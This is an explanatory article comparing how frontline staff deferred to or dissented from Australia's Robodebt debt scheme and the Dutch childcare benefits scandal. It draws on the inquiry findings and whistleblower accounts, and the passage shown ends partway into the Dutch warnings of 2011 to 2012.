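# Frontline Staff Deference and Dissent in the Robodebt and Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandals

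## The two schemes, the staff who ran them and the inquiries that followed

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared tax records with what people had declared while on income support and demanded money back where the figures did not match. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) grew out of a drive, mainly between 2009 and 2019, to recover childcare allowance from parents whose payments or paperwork were not fully in order. Both governments claimed money from many people who owed none of it or only a small part. Both have since conceded this and, as of late 2026, are still compensating people.

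In both schemes, frontline staff opened files, answered telephones and dealt with complaints, and some of them saw that something was wrong. Frontline staff here means officials who handle individual cases or speak to the people affected, as opposed to managers, policy staff and lawyers. Why they did not stop the harm is disputed. One account is that they did dissent, meaning they told a superior or an outsider that the practice was wrong, and their superiors overruled them. Another is that the designers of the schemes had removed the point at which an official could have stepped in. Some critics instead emphasise deference, meaning that officials went on checking cases but applied a computer's output or an order without testing it. A fourth view is that staff had almost no discretion to decide a case on its own facts, because the law and the savings targets set above them had already settled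 the outcome.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid income support through its Centrelink offices and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. A Royal Commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, later investigated both departments. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints much of the commission's overview of the scheme.

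DHS employees conceived the idea and put it to two ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, in February 2015. Morrison approved it, Cabinet adopted it with what the Commission considered remarkable speed, and it became part of a package in the May 2015 Budget. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. DHS planned 866,857 reviews for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later extended the measure to cover the years up to 2017–18.

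A case went through four steps:

1. DHS obtained from the tax office the income that an employer had reported for a person, and an automated system compared it with the income the person had declared to DHS.
2. Where the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and told them to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, gave details that DHS did not accept, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system applied income averaging. It divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
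4. Where the averaged amount for a fortnight was more than a person could earn before losing some benefit, DHS took it that there had been an overpayment, raised a debt and set about recovering it.

DHS could deduct the money from a current payment, demand a repayment arrangement, pass the debt to collectors or seize a tax refund. It also added a 10 per cent penalty, called a recovery fee.

An example with invented figures shows how averaging produced false debts. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in all, and then the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights, the person claims benefit and correctly declares no earnings. The system averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it attributes earnings of A$1,000 to each one, including those in which the person earned nothing. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for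 every dollar earned above A$200. A person earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$100, so the system finds an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,200, which the penalty raises to A$5,720, although the person owes nothing.

If the same person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have produced the right answer. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but the earnings of people who move on and off income support tend to vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that an assumption of stable earnings is unlikely to hold for people outside standard full-time work. The method suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalled warning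 about the problem in 2017 and finding it hard to believe that the government had really done this.

Averaging conflicted with the Social Security Act 1991, which bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The rule is meant to support people in the periods when they are in need. For example, someone who earns well in March and nothing in April needs help in April. Fortnightly income cannot be worked out from an annual total. The dates employers gave did not help much, since employers did not have to state a period more precise than the financial year. DSS's own lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

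DHS had used averaging before 2015, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real earnings. Under Robodebt it became the default for anyone who failed to disprove the averaged figure. Disproving it was hard because DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while its website, at least at first, told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Other people logged on and confirmed a correct annual income, but DHS didn't warn them on the screen that it would then average that income.

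In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the designers had reason to expect averaging in most cases. The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the automated online version of the scheme, went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week. By DHS's count on 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the OCI, had debts that rested on averaging. Some of them may well have been overpaid at some point, but averaging could not establish which ones, or by how much.

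Before Robodebt, DHS already matched its data with the tax office's, and staff called compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The officer would read the file, ask the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there was none, require the employer to supply detailed pay information. DHS raised a debt, if at all, only after these checks. Compliance officers still worked at DHS under Robodebt, but the scheme's savings depended on keeping them out of most cases. The Commission found that they, like recipients, struggled with the new online system.

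### How the Dutch childcare allowance worked

Dutch parents have been able to claim childcare allowance since 2005. The allowance covers part of the cost of care, with the amount depending on income, and parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for policy. Toeslagen (Benefits), a department of the Tax and Customs Administration, awarded, paid and recovered the money.

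Benefits paid the allowance in advance and settled the account later. The first parliamentary report on the scandal, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), traces much of the trouble to this arrangement. Until 2011, Benefits' computer system was so inadequate that staff could check claims only after awarding the money, sometimes up to five years later. A parent could spend several years' allowance on childcare before learning that Benefits disputed the entitlement.

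Benefits followed what is known as the all-or-nothing approach. If a parent had not met one of the conditions, for example because they had not paid the personal contribution in full, Benefits set the allowance for the year at zero and reclaimed everything it had paid for that year.

Suppose that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and that the parent is entitled to an allowance of €8,000. The parent's own share is €2,000, of which the parent pays €1,500 and leaves €500 unpaid. Under the all-or-nothing approach Benefits reclaims €8,000. A proportionate approach starts from the costs that someone actually met, which are €9,500. The allowance is worth 80 per cent of costs, so the parent should have received €7,600, and Benefits reclaims the difference of €400. The first claim is twenty times the second, for the same mistake in the same file. (These figures are invented too.)

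Parents could make the mistake without any bad intent. Some childcare organisations advertised "free childcare", and parents who took up the offer did not know that the rules forbade it. The committee found in its 2020 report that the slightest administrative error could lead to a demand to repay a full year's allowance.

The repayment terms made things worse. When Benefits thought a parent had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused them a personal repayment plan and required the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. A parent who owed €8,000 had to pay about €333 a month, and one who owed that amount for each of three years had to pay €1,000 a month. Parents who could not pay risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home. At the presentation of the later inquiry, its chair, the member of parliament Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters that demanded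 €125,000 at short notice, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

The scheme had no general exception for hard cases. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would have let Benefits depart from the rules in extreme circumstances. The cabinet declined, in effect arguing that Benefits had to work mechanically because it handled so many payments. Parliament considered a similar clause but did not pursue it. The Council's judicial division, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019.

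Dutch staff did more of the casework themselves than Australian staff did. Benefits employees checked parents' documents, decided on recovery and dealt with objections. From 2013, some of this work concerned applications that a self-learning risk-classification model had selected, or groups of parents that a new anti-fraud team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), had identified.

The errors in the two countries differed in what an official could have noticed. An Australian debt typically included a false statement that a person had earned money in a particular fortnight, which a payslip could disprove. In the Dutch example, the €500 really was unpaid, so an official who checked the file carefully would have confirmed the fault. The injustice was in how Benefits then responded to it.

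### Timeline, scale and compensation

| Year | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | | Childcare allowance begins, under a law without a general hardship clause |
| 2009 | | Government attention turns to fraud and improper use |
| 2011 | | A new computer system makes checks before payment possible on a larger scale |
| 2013 | | Media expose a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud; the Tax and Customs Administration sets up CAF |
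| 2015 | Cabinet adopts Robodebt; DHS starts with pilots and a manual version | |
| 2016 | DHS launches the OCI, in limited form in July and in full in September | |
| 2017 | After heavy press criticism, ministers defend the scheme and continue it | The National Ombudsman reports on the treatment of 232 families in one CAF case |
| 2019 | In November the government stops raising debts on averaging alone | In October the Council of State ends the all-or-nothing approach |
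| 2020 | The government settles a class action and cuts averaged debts to zero | The first parliamentary inquiry reports in December |
| 2023 | The Royal Commission reports in July | |
| 2024 | | The second parliamentary inquiry reports in February |
| 2026 | The Federal Court approves a second, larger settlement | A court in The Hague holds the State liable for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the scandal |

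In Australia, DHS raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that victims fell into extreme debt and went without food, and that some died by suicide.

The first class action settled for A$112 million. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. On 23 June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion that the whole 2015 package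 was meant to save.

AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive their money before the end of 2026. Parliament has exempted the payments from tax and from the income tests for other benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the legislation, dates the final Senate vote to 17 September. In the one remaining dispute about the settlement, the company that financed the action is appealing against a decision that halved its A$71 million commission (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

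The Dutch operation is larger and further from completion. By October 2026, about 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims, and the government had recognised 44,000 parents and made a first payment to each, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget is approaching €12 billion, not all of which has been spent. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary (junior minister) in charge, aims to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are still open.

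That date looks doubtful. The government's progress letter of September 2026, published online as 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), records that officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. The remaining work is mostly compensation for additional damage. Palmen told parliament that a foundation handling many of those claims was completing about 300 a month when it needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The bill may also grow, because on 25 November 2026 the court in The Hague ruled for an affected parent's children, who had sued the State over the harm they themselves had suffered. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government a week later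 in a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The figure of 44,000 recognised parents may overstate how many Benefits wronged. Seven people closely involved in the assessments, speaking anonymously to the newspaper NRC, estimated that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the investigation, which also drew on internal emails and memos. The ministry is not asking for the money back. If the sources are right, little more than half of the recognised parents, and possibly fewer, were victims as the scheme intended the term. That would still be a very large number of families, and it would not change how Benefits treated them. But the number of recognised parents depends on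 how generous the compensation rules were as well as on the extent of the original wrong, so the Australian and Dutch totals are not really comparable.

### What the inquiries examined, and what they could not show

Most of what is known about the staff comes from three official inquiries. The inquiries had different instructions, and these differed widely on frontline staff.

The Australian government set up the Royal Commission on 18 August 2022, with the former judge Catherine Holmes as Commissioner. Under the terms of reference given in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a summary of the final report, Holmes had to find out how, why and by whom the scheme was set up, how the government handled risks, concerns, complaints and legal challenges, how it used debt collectors, and what human harm and economic costs the scheme caused. The terms excluded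 no grade of official. Part of the final report deals with how administering the scheme affected DHS staff, and two of the 57 recommendations concern them directly. In the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes called for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" in the design of new programs, and for better ways for those staff to give feedback and get an answer from management.

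The government provided the Commission with over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence over 303 hours of hearings, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of the preface. The Commission also received 1,099 submissions. Even so, Holmes wrote that it lacked direct evidence of what had happened and had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other documents.

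Emails and briefs are good evidence of what policy officers, lawyers and managers told one another, but much weaker evidence of what a compliance officer said to a team leader in person, or decided not to say. The Commission's 115 witnesses were also not a representative sample of a department's workforce. Its findings can establish that particular officials objected and what happened to their objections, but probably not what share of the staff had doubts.

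The first Dutch inquiry had a far narrower task. The House of Representatives set up the committee on 2 July 2020 and wanted a report before Christmas, which it received on 17 December. Because time was short, the House asked the committee to concentrate on what ministers and the highest-ranking officials knew about the hard line on fraud, what they did to steer it, and why it lasted so long. The committee mainly examined the period from 2013 to November 2019. It heard its witnesses under oath in less than two weeks in November 2020.

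The 2020 report states that the role of lower-ranking officials was not part of the committee's task. The task also excluded blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality, and compensation after November 2019. The House's own role was formally excluded, though the committee was to mention it where it was prominent. Because the committee did not examine the role of caseworkers, the report's limited coverage of them does not show that they did nothing wrong or raised no alarm. The committee did remark that those who had the courage to "swim against the tide" deserve great respect, which at least implies that such people existed, but it could not say how many there were.

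The committee's account of the people at the top was also incomplete. It complained that ministries supplied information slowly and sometimes only in part, and said its reconstruction of events still appeared to have gaps when the report was published.

The Dutch House of Representatives then ordered a second, broader inquiry, because the first had established what happened but not how it could have happened. The new committee started in February 2022, held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023, and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024. The report filled several gaps left by the first inquiry. It examined parliament's own part in making fraud policy harsher, discriminatory risk profiles, and data sharing between agencies. It also openly criticised the courts and concluded that the organisations carrying out the policy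 had acted unlawfully.

The inquiry only partly filled the gap on frontline staff. The committee's conclusions concern institutions: the cabinet, parliament, the administrative courts and the "implementing organisations", the bodies that carry out policy. The committee was forceful about conditions inside those organisations, above all years of budget cuts and a form of funding in which money recovered from recipients became a reason to look for more fraud. This is useful evidence about the pressure on officials, but the published conclusions do not cover what individual caseworkers understood about the families in their files, or what they did when they had doubts. The inquiry also covered social security and benefits in general, so its conclusions about implementing organisations may not all apply to the Benefits department.

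A further reason for caution about both Dutch reports is that the inquiries may not have seen all the relevant documents. In April 2026 the government disclosed that the Ministry of Finance had rediscovered a "data vault" of tens of millions of documents about the scandal. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reported that the material should have gone to the second inquiry, which had closed two years earlier. One tax administration employee had known of the collection in 2022, while the ministry was still gathering papers for that inquiry, and Palmen had known since July 2025. The government regrets the delay and denies any intent to withhold information. In September, Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026) reported that the government had also accepted that the vault may contain papers owed to both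 parliamentary committees.

If officials withheld the documents on purpose, that would be a criminal offence, and a group of affected parents has gone to the police. Eelco Eerenberg, the other state secretary involved, refused to report the ministry's officials without proof of intent and wanted to wait for investigations by the firm BDO and the Maatoug committee, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). It is not yet clear whether the vault contains anything written by frontline staff.

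## The view that staff warned and were overruled: Australia

Much more is known about what Australian frontline staff said at the time, because a few of them objected in writing and DHS kept their emails. On this view, experienced officers saw early that averaging would create false debts and told their superiors, who carried on with it.

The staff's union, the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), puts the case most strongly. Its national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told The Canberra Times that every frontline worker she had spoken to had found it "obvious from day one" that the system would not work. She said many of them had raised this, and that the department had ignored, silenced and in some cases threatened them. Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, wrote in passages excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* that the alarm bells were clear to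 anyone who cared to listen, but that the people making decisions about the scheme thought only about the number of reviews and the savings.

### What frontline staff could see

Compliance officers could compare Robodebt with how they had worked before. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland who became the best-known objector, described the earlier approach in the podcast episode *The woman who exposed Robodebt*. She and her colleagues used to talk to people about how a discrepancy had arisen and look at the letters Centrelink had sent them. Often Centrelink's procedures had stopped people from doing the right thing. If officers could see that someone had not meant to defraud the government, they wrote off the debt.

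An officer who had done this for years would know that a mismatch with the tax data often had an innocent explanation. DHS also had reason to worry. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged amounts were different, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Averaging therefore rarely gave the right answer, though the figure does not show how large the differences were or who gained from them. Holmes also found the low response in the 2015 pilots alarming, because it meant that most reviews would probably end in inaccurate debts.

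Staff who dealt with the debts later in the process noticed problems too. Luke Baker was an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, reconsidering decisions that recipients disputed. He told the Commission that the way the debts came about seemed "bizarre or magical", as Bannister reported in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. The debt team used to send an explanation of each debt, but under Robodebt this was missing. Taren Preston, a DHS social worker, returned from maternity leave to find that the culture had changed and Centrelink now dismissed recipients' plight, according to another report in The Canberra Times.

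### Colleen Taylor's objections

The online platform was not ready in early 2016, so Taylor and her colleagues themselves had to raise the averaged debts that troubled her.

In January 2016 Taylor began writing to her supervisor and to the Compliance Help Desk inside DHS. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her main complaint, that officers had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. Taylor described this as colluding in a false debt and wrote that DHS was asking staff "to commit a fraudulent act".

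For example, a person's file might already contain an employer's letter showing that a job ended in December. Under the old procedure, an officer would find the letter, see that it explained the discrepancy and close the case. Under the practice Taylor described, the officer would ignore the letter and spread the earnings over months when the person had no job, raising a debt that the department's own records contradicted.

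Her emails did not stop the practice, and DHS launched the online version later that year. Holmes found that throughout 2016 DHS told the minister about unprecedented numbers of reviews and the resulting savings, but left the staff's concerns and the system's faults out of its briefings. "Overruled" may therefore be too strong for 2016, because although someone in DHS received Taylor's warning, it is not clear that anyone with the authority to stop the scheme considered it.

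Taylor kept trying. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19* (2022) lists the exhibits for the day she gave evidence. They include a reply to an update from a national manager, and a message about the online system from Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS and its most senior official. Campbell sent the message on 25 January 2017, when the press had been heavily criticising the scheme for weeks, and told staff that there had "been no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt".

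The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 contained almost the same statement as Campbell's sentence. DSS had advised that averaging on this scale would need new legislation, so the drafters left out any mention of averaging and wrote that nothing would change in how income was assessed. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that this was false and that the government repeated it in public in early 2017. When Taylor disputed Campbell's sentence, she was therefore disputing the claim that had allowed the scheme to go ahead without a change in the law, though she may well not have known that.

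Taylor replied in February 2017, in an email headed as a "respectful correction". She described herself as a loyal employee of many years who had only ever raised concerns inside the department, and told Campbell that someone was misleading her. Taylor wrote that there had in fact been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months", which dates the change to the second half of 2015, around the time of the pilots and the manual version. In the exhibit list, a longer written response and a set of prompts for staff appear next to the email, and a forwarded copy appears with her January 2016 emails. If Taylor sent all of this together, as seems likely, anyone who opened it could see that she had been making the same point for a year.

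Senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. Exhibit titles published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme show that DHS officials also drafted a written reply and revised it to include new information. A document about investigating a customer's record in the online system, apparently from November 2016, is listed among the drafts. So whoever worked on the reply probably looked into what officers were supposed to check, which was the point Taylor had raised.

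But DHS kept averaging incomes. Taylor retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change and that the program was expanding. It continued for more than two years after she left.

The minister Bill Shorten later congratulated Taylor on receiving a national honour, the OAM. He said that she had persisted at some risk to her job security and chances of promotion, and quoted Holmes's remark that DHS had not listened to people of her calibre. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone threatened Taylor. Senior officials heard her concerns, which makes her case quite different from those other staff described.

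### Jeannie-Marie Blake and the anonymous submissions

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, gave evidence to the Commission in January 2023. She had worked on one of the first pilots and has since written in The Guardian that she tried to raise the alarm from the start and thought the scheme should never go beyond the pilot stage. She summarised the response to her and others who objected as "resign, transfer or comply". Blake described her involvement in Robodebt as deeply traumatic.

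If Blake remembers the timing correctly, staff were objecting in 2015, before Taylor's emails and before the online system existed. That would have been the easiest time to stop, because DHS had raised few debts, ministers had not yet defended the scheme in public, and the purpose of a pilot is to test whether something works.

Two Centrelink employees, one of them Baker, appeared near the end of the Commission's hearings in March 2023 and described a milder form of dismissal, in which staff who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. One staff member also reported being disciplined for taking customers' concerns to management, according to InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions 'bizarre, magical'* (2023).

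The harshest accounts are in anonymous submissions from staff who feared repercussions. The Commission published a batch of these just before its final report, and *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes five of them.

A former service-centre employee wrote that staff saw from the first day that averaging did not reflect people's actual employment. They raised it at meetings with their manager and team leaders, who strongly warned them to drop the subject. When they wanted to take it higher, they were threatened and intimidated, and told that it was none of their business and to "shut up and just do" their job.

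Another writer, who worked at Centrelink from 2003 to 2020, complained as high as the national manager and the secretary about the calculation software, the methods, the policy and the incorrect debts, and also made an internal public disclosure. The writer described then being bullied and harassed, and later dismissed. According to the same submission, a woman with a debt of A$10,000 said on the telephone that she would take her own life, and within about 55 minutes, while she was still on the line, someone had reduced the debt to zero. If this is accurate, officials could cancel a debt very quickly when they chose to.

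A third person, who had loved the work, left because of Robodebt. This person wrote that frontline staff received hardly any information when the scheme started and were soon actively harming people they had learned to protect. A fourth stayed but, worn out by hearing every day from people with debts, stopped questioning decisions that were plainly wrong, drank at lunchtime and often called in sick.

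The last of the five had worked in the compliance division since the scheme was conceived. This writer reported that a colleague told an early meeting the idea was illegal, and that nobody invited the colleague to later meetings. The account seems to be second-hand, but excluding an objector in this way would leave very little trace in the files.

The fourth submission complicates the view that staff warned and were overruled. The official it describes had stopped questioning wrong decisions out of exhaustion, not trust in the computer. A colleague might have taken this silence for agreement, because an official who has stopped objecting looks the same from the outside as one who never noticed the errors. Some of the deference that other critics describe may therefore come from staff who had objected without success and given up.

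Departures probably had a similar effect. Macdonald notes that the Commission's report includes anonymous public servants who felt silenced, some of whom left the public service. DHS also had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries. These new arrivals would not have known how compliance officers used to check a debt, so they had less reason to find Robodebt unusual.

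### The disclosure of January 2017

Some staff took their concerns outside the department. On 10 January 2017 the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had spoken to a journalist. The worker, whose job involved income reviews and eligibility assessments, said that colleagues had warned DHS that computer-based data matching would lead to incorrect debts. Less than 15 minutes later, Tudge had dictated comments for the journalist. According to Holmes, none of them addressed incorrect debts.

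Fifteen minutes is not long enough to find out whether such a claim is true. This alone may not mean much, since ministers' offices often have to answer journalists quickly, and Tudge could still have investigated afterwards. He did email Campbell to ask her to call him about a whistleblower's allegations. What the government said once it had a fuller account matters more.

The government had such an account in a written summary of what a whistleblower, possibly the same person, had said. The summary named five main causes of incorrect debts, most of which resemble something the Commission later recorded.

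| What the whistleblower described | What the Royal Commission later recorded |
|---|---|
| Income counted twice because the system misidentified employers or types of income | Failures to match employers' names, which duplicated people's earnings |
| Income included that the rules exclude | Wrong treatment of particular allowances and payments |
| Wrong figures for what Centrelink had paid people | No close equivalent in the Commission's overview, though it mentions that the system sometimes deleted income people had declared |
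| A recovery fee charged where it should not apply | No evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the 10 per cent penalty |
| Directions that made it harder for compliance officers to correct errors | Taylor's emails of 2016, which described much the same problem |

Tudge also had reason to take the point about the fee seriously, because the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had complained to him about it in December 2016.

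The official response, in a media statement, was that the whistleblower's claims were "incorrect". It did not mention known faults or any work to fix them. Holmes called the denial "specious". DHS found it necessary to add a manual check, and she treated this as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

Other disclosures from the same controversy are similar. The campaign group GetUp's *Whistleblower* page describes a staff member who said that Centrelink was directing staff to ignore errors made by the data-matching computer, and GetUp says The Guardian verified the account. A Centrelink employee told the Blue Mountains Gazette that senior bureaucrats were content to release poorly developed online systems to the public and fix them later. She believed they wanted the savings and did not care what staff thought. One or both of these people may be the worker of 10 January,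 so the reports cannot be assumed to come from separate witnesses.

The whistleblower's five causes did not include averaging. DHS could have corrected all five and still raised an unlawful debt against a person whose earnings varied, even when the system had the right employer, type of income and payments. This may help to explain why DHS kept averaging, although criticism from the public and staff led it to correct some of the system's faults. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and resumed it after the Ombudsman, from whom DSS had concealed important information, reported in April that the system was consistent with the law.

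### How far the evidence goes

Nobody knows how many staff objected. Taylor, Blake, Baker and Preston spoke under their own names. Adding the staff member who reported disciplinary action, the five anonymous writers and the press sources brings the total to about a dozen, though some of these may be the same person. The true number must be higher, since several of them mention colleagues who also objected, and Johnson reports that many of the late submissions came from staff. DHS employed tens of thousands of people, so even several hundred objectors would have been a small minority of the department, though perhaps a large share of its compliance staff.

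The people who came forward are also unlikely to be typical. Staff who had fought the scheme had more reason to write to a Royal Commission than those who had applied averaging without a second thought, who had good reason to keep quiet. Donnelly's statement has the same weakness, because workers who talk to their union about Robodebt are probably the ones who disliked it. Frontline staff appeared fairly late in the hearings. Until the week in December 2022 when Taylor gave evidence, the witnesses had been senior public servants, according to a minister's article from the Department of Social Services, *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*.

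Most of the personal accounts date from 2022 or later, when the scheme was already known to have been unlawful, so staff may well remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Taylor's emails and the disclosures of January 2017 deserve the most weight because they date from when ministers were still defending the scheme. They are enough to establish that some frontline staff recognised the errors early, described them accurately and reported them to people in authority.

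The claims about threats are harder to judge. Blake and the service-centre employee give similar accounts, as does Donnelly on behalf of union members. Holmes also attributed DHS's failure to confront the scheme's flaws to its culture. However, the anonymous writers did not face questioning, and the managers they accuse have not had the chance to answer. Some managers probably did intimidate staff, though Taylor's experience suggests that others preferred to reassure them.

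Staff objected on different grounds. Taylor's emails are about accuracy and honesty. When she wrote of a "fraudulent act", which sounds like a legal claim, she was arguing that the department was disregarding evidence it already held. She did not need to know the Social Security Act to see that this was wrong. The whistleblower's summary is mostly about faults in the system. Several of the anonymous writers say that they or their colleagues called the practice illegal at the time, but no document from the period confirms this.

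Blake now writes that she immediately recognised the scheme as unlawful. In a case she has brought against the Commonwealth, she says that she raised the scheme's "validity, unfairness and ethics" (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*) and that she thought it wrong to average incomes (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). The Commonwealth denies having received concerns from her about lawfulness. Both sides could be describing the same conversations, because "validity" can mean that a debt has no legal basis or that the figure is wrong, and a team leader who heard the word in 2015 could have taken it either way.

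The distinction matters because managers can more easily deflect an objection to errors by promising to fix them, as they did when they told Taylor that they were considering her suggestions. Letting officers use the evidence on file again would have met much of her 2016 complaint, but it would not have helped people whose files contained no such evidence. An objection that the law does not allow averaging leaves no room for such a compromise.

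Even so, frontline staff would probably not have done better with a legal argument. More senior officials, who had policy authority and the backing of lawyers, had made one before the scheme started and failed to stop it. David Mason, an acting director at DSS, wrote in November 2014 that the method was flawed because the legislation required fortnightly assessment. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager there, told DHS that the proposal was inaccurate and probably unlawful. DHS responded by removing the references to averaging from its brief to ministers.

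Not everyone who worked in compliance opposed the idea. It came from DHS's own Customer Compliance Branch, whose managers were under pressure to carry out more reviews. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Jason Ryman, a director who had helped to develop it, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to wait. The Commission concluded that in the rush to finish the proposal, concerns about how undeveloped it was had gone "either unexpressed or unheard". Any concerns that went unexpressed do not fit the view that staff warned and were overruled.

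Some proposed remedies assume that the main problem was the distance between the department's leaders and its frontline staff. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline service. Russell Ayres, an associate professor at the University of Canberra who worked at DSS until 2016, told The Canberra Times that junior staff should sit in on senior leadership meetings. Either measure might have helped in 2016, when Taylor's warnings went to a help desk and the minister's briefings left such concerns out. But by February 2017, Taylor had written directly to the secretary, the minister knew of a whistleblower's allegations, and Holmes found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. Distance was no longer the problem. Staff were overruled from then on, because the people in charge had the warning and kept the scheme going.

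## The view that staff warned and were overruled: the Netherlands

Dutch officials also warned that parents were suffering, but few of the surviving warnings came from frontline staff. Most came from policy officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, senior managers at the Tax and Customs Administration and one in-house lawyer. They learned of the harm from reports, files and court rulings, whereas the Australian compliance officers had to raise the debts themselves. The main frontline exception was Pierre Niessen, who handled objections at a tax office in Oss.

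### Early signs, 2011 to 2013

In September 2011 a manager named Veringmeier, who had spent 30 years at Customs, joined Benefits to set up a team that would steer enforcement. He later testified that parents were unable to follow the rules and made an enormous number of mistakes, which Benefits took for abuse and turned into high repayment demands. According to the hearing transcript published by the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), staff either processed payments or went straight to a preliminary fraud investigation.

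Benefits had hired Veringmeier to fill that gap, so he was not dissenting. His team planned to prevent mistakes, for example by using third-party information when a parent applied, and he thinks it largely succeeded. But Benefits kept reclaiming whole years of allowance, so even a manager with a sound diagnosis and a mandate to act on it did not protect parents from the worst consequences. He also gave this account after the scandal had become public, and was describing a policy he had designed himself.

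The next warning reached a minister, Frans Weekers, the state secretary of Finance. In late 2012 he had to decide what to do about parents at De Appelbloesem, a childminder centre whose owner had committed fraud. The 2020 report of the Dutch House of Representatives records that officials advised him not to reclaim the allowance for every year, because of the consequences for parents and the risk of bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be milder still and ask only for the unpaid personal contributions. Then, on 19 December 2012, a Council of State ruling left full recovery intact. Nobody had overruled the officials, but after the ruling they withdrew their advice and told Weekers that he had no other legal option, and he gave way.

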